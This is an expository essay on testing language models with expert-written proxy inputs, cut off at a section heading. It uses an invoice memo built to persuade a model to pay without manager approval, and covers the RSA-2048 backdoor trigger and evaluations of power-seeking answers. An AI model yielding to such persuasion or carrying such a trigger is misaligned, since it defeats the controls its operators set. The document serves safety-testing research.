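# Checking whether expert-written test inputs are ahead of model-generated ones

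## Why experts write test inputs, and what "ahead" means

Developers of language models (programs trained on large bodies of text to produce more text) test them for safety mostly by giving a model some input and recording what it does. Such a test covers only the inputs the testers have. If a model follows its instructions across ten thousand emails and web pages from 2026, its developers have learned only how it behaves on that kind of text. The model may later read text written by an AI far more capable than any that exists now, and nobody can collect that text yet.

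Reading changes what models do. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked six models for their positions on political questions such as gun control, had them read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures, and asked again. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2% and GPT-5's by 13.5%. In tasks where choosing one tool over another implied a political stance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices shifted by 25.6%, roughly twice the shift in its stated positions. Debate shifted some models further. After ten rounds with another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated positions had shifted by 54.7%. The study used 2025 models and the reading was ordinary published prose, so the results don't show how far a more capable writer could shift a model. They do make it hard to assume that good behaviour on one body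 of text carries over to another.

How much testers should worry is less clear. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers a future in which people hand safety research over to AI systems. The alignment of those systems (roughly, their tendency to pursue what people want from them) would have to withstand "memetic drift", gradual change as ideas pass from one AI to another. Redwood Research expects some of the behavioural tests to differ massively from real use, but its strategy also assumes that ordinary changes over time are unlikely, by themselves, to make well-built tests highly misleading. The assumption does not cover "hijacks", inputs that turn a model to someone else's ends and that might spread between AIs. Testers who accept it have less reason to write stand-ins for future content in general, but still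 have reason to write them for hijacks.

A proxy input is a test input that someone writes today to stand in for content that a future, more capable AI might produce. Alignment research relies on many kinds of substitutes. As *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains, developers cannot safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to study something measurable instead.

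Suppose a company uses a model to process invoices and instructs it to hold every payment above $10,000 until a manager approves it. A tester wants to know whether a much more capable AI could talk the model out of that instruction. She asks a philosopher of law to write a two-page memo and puts it among the invoice files. Without ever asking the model to disobey, the philosopher argues that the approval rule exists to protect the company from loss, that the manager is away, that the penalty for late payment on this contract is larger than the invoice, and that a faithful reading of the rule therefore favours paying now. The model that processes the invoices is the target model, meaning the model being tested. The memo is a proxy input, and thirty such memos used together as one test would make a proxy set.

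### People in the place of machines

The best-known argument for using people in place of future AI systems is in Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted to study debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The method works only if honest debaters tend to win, which depends on how well people judge. In 2019 nobody could test this with AI debaters, because natural-language debate was well beyond the systems of the time. OpenAI's short statement of the same proposal, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), says that where a problem shows up only in discussion of complex, value-laden questions, current machine learning "may be too weak to uncover the issue".

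Irving and Askell proposed that people play the AI debaters. They called this a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person does the work of a machine that does not exist yet, though in their version everyone would know about the substitution. The philosopher who wrote the invoice memo likewise stands in for a future AI writer, but the memo's reader is today's model, whereas a person judges the debates in Irving and Askell's experiments.

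Both designs require the person to produce something that current models cannot. This hardly needed checking in 2019, but it does now that models debate fluently and AI systems have out-persuaded expert human debaters in an experiment. If a current model can write memos like the philosopher's, the tester could generate ten thousand of them overnight, and a target model that holds the payment after reading his has only shown that it can handle writing already in circulation. If the model pays the invoice, the developers have still found a real weakness, whoever could have written the memo. But a proxy set that contains nothing beyond what current models write is obsolete, because a pass no longer supports the inference that the model is safe against future content.

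Irving and Askell also saw that a human stand-in can mislead even when no machine could replace it. They warned that honesty might win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters, even though practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Training the debaters and keeping the frequent winners helps, but there may still be a better strategy that nobody in the pool has found. The memo has the same weakness, because a better argument may exist even if the target model resists one philosopher's best attempt.

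Human limits can distort the result in a different way. In a game that Irving and Askell tried informally, two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. A judge could ruin the game by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that quickly. An AI liar might not, so if the honest person won under that rule, we would learn little about whether an honest AI would win.

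### Three meanings of "ahead"

Calling the memo ahead of what models write can mean that a competent reader judges it better, that it affects the target model more strongly, or that it is further along than current model writing in the direction models are changing. People easily switch between these meanings, and a text can be ahead in one sense but behind in another.

Judgement is the easiest to measure. The tester asks a generator, meaning a model that writes texts for comparison with the experts' work, to write a memo for the same purpose. In a blind comparison, a judge, perhaps a second philosopher, reads both memos and picks the stronger without knowing who or what wrote either. A side's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and it depends on how the tester counts ties. Suppose the expert wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the generator wins 25 and the judge calls 15 even. The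 expert's win rate is 60% if ties count as failures to win, 67.5% if each counts as half a win, and about 71% if the tester drops them.

The generator's score also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best work, for instance through better prompting, further training on similar texts or choosing the best of many samples. Suppose a single draft from the generator has a one in ten chance of beating the philosopher's memo. The chance that at least one of twenty independent drafts beats it is then 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, though the tester still needs a way to pick out the winning draft. The claim "current models cannot write this" is about models under serious elicitation, so failure on a single low-effort prompt is not enough to support it.

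A memo's effect on the target model has to be measured differently. The tester runs the invoice task many times with the philosopher's memo in the files, many times with the generator's, and many times with neither, and counts how often the model pays without approval. The model might pay in 4% of runs after reading the philosopher's memo and in 9% after reading a flat, competent one from the generator, even though the judges preferred the philosopher's by a wide margin. A string of odd characters that happened to make the model pay without approval would also be far ahead in effect, though no judge would choose it as the better argument.

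Research on human readers gives good reason to expect such gaps. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own view. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that messages people view favourably are often more persuasive, but that making a message better liked does not necessarily change more attitudes.

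*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that illustrate this. In pre-tests, participants rated several messages as significantly more persuasive than a control. The researchers then gave four messages to separate groups, and all four raised people's intentions to follow health guidance compared with no message. But across three studies, none consistently did better than a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to work at first, but showed no significant effect about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. The researchers could not tell whether the first result was a false positive or whether opinion had hardened in between.

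The same separation appears with AI readers, in a task quite different from the invoice case. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, and varied the explanation attached to the answer. On average, a plain justification lowered the models' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5. Three models, two of them also among the 14 judges, rated each technique for persuasive rhetoric, and those ratings had no correlation with the technique's effect (a rank correlation of 0.00). When the model writing the explanation could see the image, threats, which were rated highest, lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and information-dense argument, which was rated lowest, lowered it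 by 14.4.

The study does not show that judged quality is useless as a guide to effect, because rhetoric is only one part of what a competent judge would look for in the philosopher's memo, and accepting a wrong answer about a chart is less serious than dropping an instruction. The techniques that worked best differed considerably among the 14 models, and two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. "Stronger in effect" therefore needs a named target model, since a memo that is ahead for one model may be behind for another.

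The remaining sense of "ahead" is the closest to what a proxy input is for, and the hardest to measure. A future AI's memos will presumably differ from today's in some of the ways that today's differ from those of earlier models. If so, the philosopher's memo should go further in the same direction. Being different from today's memos is not enough, since people and AIs are good at different things and an expert may excel in ways that models are not moving toward.

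We can make this idea exact by describing each memo with a list of numbers x, one for each feature the tester cares about. Let m₁ be the average list for an older model generation (one step in a series of successively released models) and m₂ the average for the newest. The difference m₂ − m₁ is the direction of change, and a memo's position along it is the dot product x · (m₂ − m₁). A memo is ahead in this sense if its position is higher than that of nearly everything the newest generation writes.

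Suppose memos are compared on two features, the number of objections anticipated and the number of jokes. The older generation averages 3 objections and 1 joke, and the newest averages 7 and 1, so the direction of change is (4, 0). A memo therefore scores 4 points per objection and none for jokes, and an average memo from the newest generation scores 28. If the philosopher anticipates 6 objections and makes 4 jokes, he scores 24. Judges may prefer his memo, and the target model may even yield to it more often, but it is behind the newest generation on these features. A colleague who anticipates 12 objections in dull prose scores 48 and may lose every blind comparison. The method has two weaknesses. Someone has to choose the features and put them on a common scale, and the next generation may not continue in a straight line.

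Being able to tell the sources apart does not show whether the expert's inputs are ahead either. A discriminator is a person or program that tries to tell which of two sources a text came from. A discriminator that separated the philosopher's memos from the generator's every time might be relying on the jokes or on his spelling.

### Who counts as an expert

The "expert" in published comparisons may be anyone from a paid crowdworker to a world champion, and results depend heavily on which. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes research in which participants rated the arguments in vaccine messages from GPT-3, a model released in 2020, as stronger than those in official US messages. If the standard for the invoice memo were a public agency's routine writing, models might have passed it years ago, at least in readers' judgment, but we would still know little about how they compare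 with the best writer a tester could hire.

The kind of skill matters as much as the amount. Irving and Askell pointed out that specialists in a subject may have no training in building misleading but self-consistent stories, and may be "experts only in trying to tell the truth". The philosopher of law may understand the purposes of rules very well without knowing what makes a language model drop one. For that memo, someone with no legal credentials who has spent a year finding ways to make models fail might be the better expert.

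Judges raise the same difficulty. A second philosopher may well be able to tell which memo contains the better argument and still have little idea which one will get the invoice paid. Evidence on whether experts predict the effects of messages better than laypeople is mixed, and both studies cited here concern human audiences. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and his coauthors asked political professionals and members of the public to predict how well 172 campaign messages on 21 issues would work. The professionals did no better, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners of behavioural science predicted the effects of seven messages more accurately than laypeople did, although all the groups overestimated the effects.

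## Placing human-written inputs on a scale of model generations

A blind comparison with one model gives the tester a win rate, which shows whether judges prefer the philosopher's invoice memos to that model's. She can't use it to predict how long his lead will last, because she doesn't know how much a new release usually gains. She can find out by rating the experts and several model generations on one scale, as a chess federation rates players who have never met.

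The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a score sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring side a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Conversely, if i wins a share P of its comparisons with j, i's score minus j's is the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Since only differences matter, the tester can set one competitor's score to zero and measure the others relative to it.

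The experts are scored as one more competitor alongside the model generations. Their score stays fixed because their inputs don't change, while each new generation will usually score higher than the last. The data can come from blind comparisons like those in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional work, as long as someone repeats the comparisons for each generation.

### A worked example

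In this invented example, four successive model generations write memos for the same thirty tasks as the experts. Judges compare 200 pairs for each generation and have to pick a winner in every pair.

| Generation | Experts' wins out of 200 | Experts' win rate | Log-odds | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 85% | 1.73 | 80–90% |
| 2 | 140 | 70% | 0.85 | 64–76% |
| 3 | 110 | 55% | 0.20 | 48–62% |
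| 4 | 80 | 40% | −0.41 | 33–47% |

With the experts' score set to zero, the four model generations have log-odds scores of −1.73, −0.85, −0.20 and 0.41. A straight line between generations 3 and 4 reaches zero, where the models match the experts, after 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.41) of the distance, or about a third of the way. Generation 4 is therefore the first to overtake the experts in this example, and the fraction shows how close generation 3 came.

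The experts' win rate falls by 15 percentage points with each model generation, but on the log-odds scale the first step is 0.89 and the next two are 0.65 and 0.61. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, models must improve more to raise their win rate from 15% to 30% than from 45% to 60%.

The tester can also use the size of a step to express a lead in generations. Suppose she commissions better memos, and they beat generation 4's in 77% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 1.2. At 0.6 per generation, the new set is two generations ahead. That lead will last two generations only if models keep improving at the same pace.

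These four win rates can't test whether the model fits, because the tester has four scores to choose and can always find ones that reproduce the data exactly. To check the fit, she needs comparisons between the generations themselves, which require no new expert writing. The experts' odds against generation 1 are 17 to 3, and generation 4's odds against the experts are 3 to 2. Multiplying these gives predicted odds of 8.5 to 1 that generation 4 beats generation 1, a win rate of 89%. If judges preferred generation 4 only 70% of the time, one score per competitor would not be enough to describe their choices.

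### How many comparisons it takes

Two hundred pairs are too few to establish that the experts' 55% against generation 3 is a real lead. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 62%. That range includes 50%, so generation 3 may already match the experts.

How many pairs would settle the matter depends on the true win rate p. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from parity, with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs roughly

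n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

If p is 55%, the tester needs about 780 pairs. With only 200, she would detect the difference less than a third of the time. A true win rate of 60% requires slightly fewer than 200 pairs, while 52% requires about 4,900. The number of pairs needed grows as the two sides get closer, so it is largest near the overtaking point, where she most wants an answer.

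She can get a more precise estimate from the same judgements by using all four generations. A straight line through the four log-odds crosses zero at 3.34, with a 95% interval from about 3.1 to 3.6. If she uses only the generations on either side of each possible crossing, the interval runs from about 2.9 to 3.7. The narrower interval depends on every generation gaining the same amount, and the steps of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.61 support that only roughly.

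These calculations also treat the 200 pairs as independent, which they probably aren't. Each of the thirty expert memos appears in about seven comparisons, and a memo that wins once is likely to win again. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of comparisons per memo and ρ is the correlation between results for the same memo. If ρ is 0.2, the 200 pairs carry about as much information as 94 independent ones, and the interval for generation 3 widens to about 45–65%. Commissioning more memos would then narrow the interval more than hiring more judges to reread the same thirty.

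### One draft or the best of many

So far the experts have faced single drafts, which understate what a model can do under serious elicitation.

If an expert's memo is better than 80% of what a model writes for the same task, it beats one randomly chosen draft 80% of the time. To beat the best of ten independent drafts, it has to beat all ten, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With only four drafts, the expert's chance is already below half, at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Going from one draft to the best of ten from the same model moves the expert's log-odds of winning from 1.39 to −2.12, a bigger shift than the one between generations 1 and 4 in the worked example.

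A memo at the 99th percentile does much better. It beats the best of ten drafts 90% of the time, but the best of a hundred only 37% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes a perfect selector, someone or something that always recognises the draft the judges would like most. Real selectors make mistakes, but even a mediocre one can erase the expert's lead. If a selector finds the best of the ten drafts half the time and otherwise picks at random, the memo from the 80th percentile wins about 45% of the time. Further training can also improve a model's work, and it has shifted expert readers' preference from human prose to a model's.

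Very different proxy sets can also have the same average win rate. Suppose all thirty memos in one set sit at the 55th percentile of generation 3's drafts, while in another set half sit at the 90th percentile and half at the 20th. Both sets win 55% of comparisons with single drafts. Against the best of ten drafts, the uniform set wins about 0.3% of the time and the mixed set wins about 17%, almost entirely because of its fifteen strong memos. A tester who looked only at the average would miss that half of the mixed set is worth keeping and the other half is well behind generation 3.

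Experts also select among their drafts. If the philosopher wrote five memos and submitted the one he judged best, his win rate reflects a best-of-five selection. This is a good way to build a proxy set, but the win rate means little unless the tester reports how many drafts each side produced and who chose among them.

### How hard a question is, and who could have written it

Educational testing has a model that looks almost identical, and a tester could easily take it for a shortcut. Item response theory describes how likely a person of ability θ is to answer a question correctly. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, give the version behind Brazil's national high school exam:

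P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and c is the chance of a correct guess. When a = 1 and c = 0, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, with a test-taker and a question as the two competitors.

But b places the question according to the ability needed to answer it, and the formula doesn't include the ability of whoever wrote it. For example, anyone with a laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes and ask for the factors, which is a very hard question that takes little skill to write.

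Item response theory would place each invoice memo by how capable a target model has to be to keep holding the payment. The guessing term c would cover models that hold the payment only because they never opened the memo. This scale measures a memo's effect, so a string of odd characters could score near the top even if a simple search program had produced it. A tester may well want to know which inputs are hard to resist, but she would still have to check separately whether current models can write them.

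Estimating b properly takes responses from many test-takers. Models are poor at rating the difficulty of exam questions by reading them, so their ratings of the inputs may not be a good substitute. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, gave a range of models questions from a college-admission reading and writing test and asked whether each was easy, medium or hard. They scored the answers with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and that penalises calling a hard question easy four times as heavily as calling it medium. GPT-4.1 scored highest among the prompted models, at 0.578, while a smaller language model trained on labelled questions reached 0.625.

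The more capable models were worse at recognising hard questions. GPT-5.4 rated fewer than 5% of the hard questions as hard and 57% as easy, while GPT-4.1 rated 43% as hard. GPT-5's score also fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning effort to about 0.2 with medium or high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that can easily answer a question underestimates how hard it is for students. When they told GPT-5 to respond as a weak student, its score on the questions without figures rose from 0.14 to 0.43, but across models such instructions had mixed and generally limited effects.

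Brant and colleagues found the same bias when they compared ten models' ratings of 1,031 Brazilian exam questions with official difficulty values derived from students' answers. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but the models systematically underestimated difficulty and did markedly worse on questions with images. Both studies used exam questions rather than memos, and neither had models judge what other models would find hard to resist. Still, the results give a tester little reason to let a capable model sort her proxy inputs by reading them, since it might well class the hardest ones as easy.

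### Is one scale enough?

Giving each competitor a single score assumes that people and models improve along the same line. A reader of Irving and Askell's proposal to have people play AI debaters doubted this, arguing that advanced AIs will probably have a very different profile of capabilities from humans, so the debate rules that work best for people may not work best for AIs.

The same problem can arise with the invoice memos. Suppose half of the 200 comparisons with generation 3 involve memos that argue from the purpose of a rule, and half involve memos that argue from the details of long contracts. If the experts win 75% of the comparisons on purpose memos and 35% of those on contract memos, their overall win rate is 55%, as in the worked example. But no single overtaking point describes both kinds of memo, because models passed the experts on contract memos some time ago and haven't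 yet caught up on purpose memos.

Projections of how well human testers will do against future models often rely on a single scale. For example, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gave human testers one fixed benchmark score and projected that they would succeed less often at making models misbehave as the models grew stronger.

If experts and models have different strengths, the tester can partly answer the objection by keeping a separate scale for each kind of memo and retiring the expert-written memos of each kind once models overtake them. This requires more comparisons, because each scale needs its own. With five kinds of memo, detecting a true 55% win rate in each would take about 3,900 pairs in total.

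Irving and Askell instead hoped for relative results. Even if an experiment with people cannot show how often honest debaters will win among AIs, it may show that one set of debate rules is reliably better than another, and that finding may be more likely to carry over to AIs. The reader was sceptical, since the best rules may depend on what the debaters are good at, but granted that such results would be better than none if researchers could safely settle the remaining uncertainty by testing real AIs. For proxy inputs, the corresponding hope is that a target model that resists the experts' memos better than its rivals will also resist future memos better. That seems plausible to me only when the models differ greatly, and it would not show whether the best of them is safe enough.

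Even with separate scales, a Bradley-Terry score measures only what judges prefer, so the tester still has to check whether the experts' memos go further in the direction that models are changing.

### Content that nobody can write yet

People may be unable to write any substitute for some future content. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, involving RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody knew the number's two prime factors when Hubinger wrote.

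A model could behave well until its input contains the two factors of a particular large number, and then behave badly. The model needs only one multiplication to recognise the factors. Its developers might train a second model, an adversary, to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. Even with complete information about how the trick works, the adversary could not produce the input without factoring the number. Training it on a smaller number wouldn't help, because the model checks for the factors of this one. But somebody may eventually publish the factors, and they may then appear in the model's input during ordinary use.

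Hubinger points out that the same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. The condition might also be something that nobody has shown to exist, in which case the model's developers couldn't be sure there was an input to look for.

An input of this kind has no useful place on the Bradley-Terry scale. Neither experts nor current models can write it, so we can't learn about it by comparing them. A future author who could always write it would win every comparison with authors who never can, and the log-odds of a 100% win rate are infinite. Thirty memos that beat every current model would be no better at exposing this failure than thirty bad ones.

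To get around this problem, Christiano proposes that the adversary describe an input instead of writing it. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on anything that fits the description, or "pseudo-input", such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The descriptions have to be limited, because a model could hardly avoid failing on one that already specifies the failure, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger's version addresses this by also considering how likely a matching input is to occur in real use.

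The overseer then has the problem of having no matching input to run the model on. Hubinger hopes that an overseer more capable than the model, with good tools for inspecting its internal workings, could still estimate what the model would do. If such tools work, they cover cases that no proxy set can. But they would replace expert-written inputs in those cases, and a tester with only a set of memos and a record of the model's behaviour can't use them.

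The RSA-2048 model is a deliberately extreme case. Much of what worries the tester of the invoice model varies by degree. For example, one memo answers eight objections in advance and another answers twelve. A skilled person can write a memo that falls between today's model-written memos and those of a later model. A human-written stand-in is therefore at least possible for this kind of content, and the tester can use the scale to see how far ahead it is.

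Other content falls between the two. A future memo might rest on a discovery nobody has made yet, such as a real flaw in the payment software that makes holding the invoice dangerous. The philosopher could write a memo claiming such a flaw, but a target model able to check would find the claim false. The tester needed to know how the model handles a true claim, but would learn only how it handles a false one.

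## Human-written and model-written safety tests compared

To rank experts against successive generations of models, a tester needs texts that people and models wrote for the same purpose. Hardly anyone has collected such texts for safety tests. The closest comparison began in 2022 with a generator that is now far out of date and questions much simpler than the philosopher's invoice memo.

### The tests Anthropic's models wrote

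Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used language models at the AI company Anthropic to write 154 test sets on personality, politics, ethics, social bias and risks from advanced AI. Of these, 133 consist of short statements such as "I dislike reading fictional stories", and the target model has to answer whether it would say each one.

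To make one of these sets, the researchers gave the generator a description of a person or an AI system. The generator wrote 5,000 statements that someone fitting the description would agree with and 5,000 that they would disagree with. A second model estimated how likely each statement was to be labeled correctly, and the researchers kept at most the top 500 of each kind.

Crowdworkers then checked at least 100 items from every set, with three people reading each item. They rated the items 4.4 out of 5 for relevance on average, and a majority agreed with 95.5% of the labels. But some commented that many statements were barely reworded versions of others, and that the items got worse as the topics became more complex.

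A correctly labeled item also isn't necessarily useful. When Perez and colleagues asked for statements that a follower of the philosopher Derek Parfit would reject, the generator produced "I support slavery". Parfit's followers would reject that, but so would nearly everyone else, so the item can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

The comparison with human writers covered sixteen further topics related to advanced AI, such as whether a model's answers favor gaining power or letting its developers change its goals. Each item was a question with two possible answers. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten examples, showed the generator five at a time, and collected 60,000 candidate questions. A filter kept the best 500, and the researchers then repeated the process with the answer positions swapped. Crowdworkers given similar instructions wrote between 300 and 1,000 questions per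 topic.

The human-written questions scored slightly higher overall. Raters found the labels correct for 97% of them, against 93% of the model-written ones, and gave them 4.39 out of 5 for relevance, against 4.13. On some topics, the model-written set was better. Perez and colleagues concluded that the model-written sets approached the quality of the human-written ones, which is fair, although the model-written sets had more than twice the rate of wrong labels (7% against 3%).

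The model's questions had also been heavily filtered, with only about one candidate in 120 kept. Perez and colleagues describe no comparable filter for the crowdworkers' questions. So in 2022, questions from paid writers who were not experts, apparently with little selection, were still slightly ahead of the best that a filter could find among a model's many attempts.

Perez and colleagues also compared the results that human-written and model-written tests gave on target models. Winogender, a set of 60 hand-written sentences from 2018, tests whether a model associates occupations with genders, for example by expecting a nurse to be "she". The models of 2022 couldn't reliably write valid sentences like these when asked directly, so the researchers spent 40 hours building a series of generation and filtering steps, which produced 3,000 sentences. They measured how closely each target model's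 choice of pronouns followed the real share of women in each occupation. For all but the smallest of the basic models, the new set's average was more precise and fell within the hand-written set's range of uncertainty.

On that measure, sentences that models produced with human help had already replaced a set that researchers wrote by hand. But a Winogender sentence has to meet a short list of explicit rules that a filter can check. Nobody has a similar list for what makes the philosopher's memo a good stand-in for a future AI's argument.

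### A second look in 2024

Two years later, a re-examination of the sixteen advanced-AI topics found much larger differences between human-written and model-written questions. People had written roughly a third of the 24,500 or so published questions. The researchers put both kinds to two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If both sets measured the same tendency equally well, a model should have shown that tendency about equally often on each.

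The average difference between the human-written and model-written sets was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A tester with only one set would have judged Haiku either fairly safe or very worrying, depending on which set they used.

The researchers ran the questions four times and found statistically significant differences in 14 of the 16 topics. This rules out chance variation in the models' answers as the cause of those differences, but repeating the same questions can't show whether new questions from the same writers would produce the same differences.

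The extreme case may also be partly an error. The re-examination found that the answer keys for the model-written power-seeking and wealth-seeking sets were entirely inverted, and the researchers don't state whether they corrected the keys before calculating the 88%. If they didn't, the true figure is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13. The keys were probably inverted after the 2022 checks, because raters could hardly have agreed with 93% of the labels overall if two of the sixteen sets had been entirely wrong.

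Other defects would also affect a target model's answers. Some model-written items had notes such as "DON'T PICK THIS" beside the answers, some contained no question, and some appeared ten or more times. Every human-written item ended with "Answer:", but none of the model-written items did. Some of the gap may therefore come from formatting and mistakes rather than the content of the questions.

The same caution applies to the attempt to separate the two sources by their text. The researchers converted each question into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning and wording. A simple classifier that draws a flat boundary between two groups of embeddings identified the source of 99% of the questions, although the researchers had trouble telling them apart when they read a random sample. A near-perfect split can have trivial causes when each question is represented by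 so many numbers.

### Two judges, two rankings

To compare quality, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score every question from 1 to 10. It also scored the 160 examples that Anthropic's researchers had written to guide the original generator. The results reverse the ranking from 2022:

| Who wrote the questions | Correct labels, according to crowdworkers | Relevance out of 5, according to crowdworkers | Quality out of 10, according to GPT-4o mini |
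|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 97% | 4.39 | 7.2 |
| Anthropic's researchers | not compared | not compared | 7.5 |
| Anthropic's model | 93% | 4.13 | 8.1 |

The two kinds of judge had different instructions, which may explain much of the reversal. Crowdworkers rated whether a question was a good test of the stated behaviour. GPT-4o mini followed a detailed scale that gave 7 points to a sound question asking directly what the model prefers, and 8 or more to one describing a realistic situation in which the model's choice would reveal its preference. If the crowdworkers mostly wrote direct questions, those questions would score about 7 however well written they were.

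The researchers chose a judge from a different company than the generator's, because models tend to favour their own writing, and checked a sample of its scores by hand. Even so, a difference of 0.9 points from one small model is weak evidence that the model-written questions were better tests, especially when those sets also contained the duplicates and stray hints. The difference does undermine the assumption that human-written questions are the standard for judging the others.

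The researchers were the only writers in the comparison with relevant expertise. Their own examples scored 7.5, above the crowdworkers' questions but below the model's, which scored 8.1. This doesn't show that the model outperformed experts who were trying their hardest, because the researchers wrote their examples to show a generator what to do, and the generator's questions had passed a filter that discarded more than 99% of the candidates.

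The re-examination includes another check that a tester could use on her own proxy set. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini to answer each question in the most power-seeking way it could, and then in the least. If both answers were the same, the question couldn't measure power-seeking. For the invoice memos, the tester could tell one copy of the target model to pay whatever happens and another to hold the payment whatever happens. If both copies do the same thing, something in the task is broken, whoever wrote the memo.

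### What a newer generator could reproduce

The researchers then had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the questions again from the original definitions and examples. The average gap between a target model's responses to human-written and model-written questions fell to 2 or 3 percentage points. The classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%.

The researchers had first extracted the main topics from the human-written questions, such as the appeal of power or the American presidency, and told the new generator to write about them. They report that they could close the gap this far only with those topics. The model looks as if it had overtaken the crowdworkers, or at least matched them, but the experiment changed the generator and supplied the topics at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. Giving the old generator the same topics would have helped to separate the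 two effects.

That matters more for proxy inputs than for these short questions. Suppose the tester shows a generator the philosopher's central idea, that a faithful reading of the approval rule favours paying now, and it writes a memo that works as well as his. She has learned that the generator can carry out the idea, but not whether it would have thought of it, and a future AI's advantage might lie mostly in thinking of such ideas. She should run the comparison twice, once with only the task description and once with the expert's themes. If the generator fails at first but succeeds with the themes, the expert is still contributing the idea, and the tester can use the generator to produce many variations on it.

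The researchers left the human topics out of their final sets to get more variety. Before filtering, GPT-4o mini gave these questions an average quality score of 8.1, the same as the 2022 questions, despite two years of progress in the generator. Discarding every question that scored below 7 necessarily raised the average, to 8.5, so the increase is not evidence of better writing. The gap in responses had nearly closed when the topics matched, so a tester who tracked only the quality score would have missed whatever had changed.

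At best, these results suggest that by 2024 a good model could replace crowdworkers in writing short multiple-choice questions about a model's stated preferences. They don't directly show whether a model could replace the philosopher, who has two pages to build an argument in a memo that the target model reads in the middle of its work.

### Does the author make a difference to the result?

A tester may care only whether changing who wrote a text changes the test's outcome, even if the text's origin is detectable. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) swapped model-written text for human-written text in a test of research skill, not safety. Models had to organise the papers cited in 72 published surveys into a tree of topics, and each tree was compared with the one the survey's authors had drawn. In some versions, the models also received summaries of the papers or statements of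 the papers' main tasks and contributions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally wrote these, but as a check, researchers in the field wrote their own for all 72 surveys.

The test covered six models, each at two reasoning settings. One score measured how closely the chain of topics above each paper matched the experts' tree. Replacing the machine-written text with the researchers' changed the average on this score by at most 0.75 percentage points. This does not show that authorship made no difference, because the score could hardly have changed whatever the models read. They scored only 28 to 29%, and a list of papers with no organisation scores 27.5%.

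The other score, which measures how well the models grouped the papers and corrects for chance, changed more. At the lower reasoning setting, the six models averaged 25.6% with machine-written summaries and 27.8% with the researchers' summaries. The published results for the same models without summaries average about 27.9%. The machine-written summaries seem to have made the grouping slightly worse, while the researchers' summaries did not.

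This difference may be partly luck, since it was the largest of four and the other three were half a point or less. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the source of the text doesn't explain why models fall short of the experts. The more useful lesson for a tester is to check that her measure can detect a difference. If the target model pays the invoice in 0 or 1% of runs whatever memo it reads, the expert and the generator will look equally good even if one is ahead.

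Origin seems to matter more when models grade mathematical work. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how well models grade real students' reasoning and synthetic reasoning, and found that they did substantially worse on the students' work. Most tests of model graders use model-written answers, whose style and typical mistakes are relatively familiar to the graders. The gap doesn't show that the human writing was better, since the writers were students. Human text can be hard for a model just because it is unfamiliar, and a philosopher's memo might be hard for the target model for the same reason.

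### Which model stands for "current models"?

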